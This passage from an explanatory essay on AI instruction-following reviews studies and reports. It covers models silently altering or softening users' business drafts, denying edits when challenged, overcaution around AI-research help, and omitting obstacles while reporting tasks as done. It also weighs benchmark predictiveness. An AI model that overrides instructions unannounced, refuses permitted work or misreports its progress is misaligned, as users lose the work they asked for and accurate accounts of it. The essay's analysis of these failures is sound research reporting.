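A model can also produce a polished document that differs from what the user asked for. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful business tasks, such as drafting negotiated payment terms or writing a personnel policy. Models were expected to write what the user asked for, or to keep any suggested changes clearly separate from the draft. A reply counted as an override if it weakened or altered the instructions without saying so.

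Claude Opus 5.5 altered the task on 42.8% of the prompts and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%. Among those, Gemini 4 Neon reached 13.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol 12.4%, while the remaining eleven averaged about 4.5%. The gap between the two Claude models and the others was widest in legal work, where the Claude models altered 70.8% of the tasks and the others 19.9%.

These rates count a missing response as no override. Excluding missing responses raises the rates to 46.3% for Opus and 35.8% for Fable, which implies that about 11 of Opus's responses and 25 of Fable's were missing. Counting them this way makes the two Claude models look slightly better, so it can't explain their high rates.

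How strictly the evaluator defines an override matters more. Cutting a penalty clause in half plainly changes the user's terms. Adding a sentence of caution to the clause is a milder change that the user can easily see and delete. A test that counts both will produce a much higher rate than one that counts only the first. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but a statistical test wouldn't reveal whether the judge consistently treated caveats too harshly. AlShikh also has a commercial interest, as a co-founder of Writer, which sells its own language models to businesses. That is a good reason to want someone else to repeat the test, though it isn't evidence that the result is wrong.

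AlShikh then challenged the Claude models on 65 of the overrides, over four turns each. In 75.4% of cases the model admitted that it had substituted its own judgment, and in 20.0% it deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats. Models tend to agree with a user who accuses them of something, so their admissions don't establish what caused the edits.

Anthropic had answered a related complaint a few days before the paper appeared. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026), a Gizmodo article, describes users who believed that Claude was undermining their machine learning research. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research when people use the model, but that it had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills in training. The company attributed the rest to too much caution. Caution could also explain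 softened contracts and personnel policies, but Anthropic's reply was only about research.

Models can fail to report problems as well as change instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. If the office manager's model couldn't find one supplier's file, it might guess at what to write in that supplier's email and report all 50 as done. This resembles models' failure to mention contradictory constraints, but here the user can't discover the problem by rereading the prompt.

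### Could the model have complied?

Several of these studies help distinguish cases where a model could not follow an instruction from cases where it could have but did not. The user sees the same result either way, but the developer needs a different remedy for each.

Camassa and Shiller's fixed phrases give the cleanest comparison because they come in pairs that are equally easy to write, such as "I love being helpful" and "I hate being helpful", or "The earth is round" and "The earth is flat". Claude Opus 4.6 kept to the agreeable or true phrase 87% of the time and to the disagreeable or false one 6% of the time, so the content of the instruction mattered. Llama 3.3 70B showed almost no gap. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026), which tests whether models follow instructions that lower their payoff, also found that models of similar size and ability behaved quite differently. It concludes that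 compliance there reflects how developers designed a model more than how capable it is.

Most of Shin's models read files one at a time when told not to use the shortcut, so they were evidently able to. OpenAI reports that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduces how often its models fail to mention obstacles, so those models can report them too. Other failures look more like inability. In CCTU, o3 left most of its violations uncorrected even after the program had explained them, and the models tested in AGENTIF often misjudged whether a condition applied. Fable 5.2's limited research skills are hard to classify. The model may be unable to do the work, but only because Anthropic trained it that way.

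IFEval and IFBench mostly measure whether a model can satisfy a constraint, because nothing in its training conflicts with an instruction such as a ban on commas. In longer work, an instruction may compete with a faster method, a habit of caution or the pattern of the conversation so far, which helps explain why single-prompt scores predict compliance there so poorly.

### How much an IFBench score predicts

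Camassa and Shiller found a correlation of 0.55 between IFBench scores and compliance on the real tasks. If the relationship is linear, IFBench scores account for about 30% of the variance in compliance between models (0.55²). With only 13 models, the estimate is very rough. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.84, and the correlation narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052). For fixed phrases, the correlation was not significant either. The models date from early 2026 or before, and the study covers only one of the difficulties of longer work.

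The remaining evidence is indirect but supports the same conclusion. On Vasileva's single prompts with eight constraints, GPT-5.2 did far worse than Claude 4.6 Opus, partly because it often refused to attempt them. Yet GPT-5.2 came first on CCTU's strict measure. The settings differed, and a three-point gap on 200 tasks is small, but the single-prompt result gave no reason to expect that ranking.

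Different tests of longer work also rank models differently. Llama 3.3 70B was the best of 13 models at keeping to a fixed phrase despite a competing pattern, but among the worst of six at reading files one by one. Compliance in longer work may not be a single skill that IFBench could predict. A model with a low IFBench score will probably struggle with format and length in long tasks too, since they involve the same constraints. But a high score is little evidence of whether the model will open all 50 files, or mention the one it couldn't find. The office manager would learn more by trying the model on five suppliers and reading the tool log.
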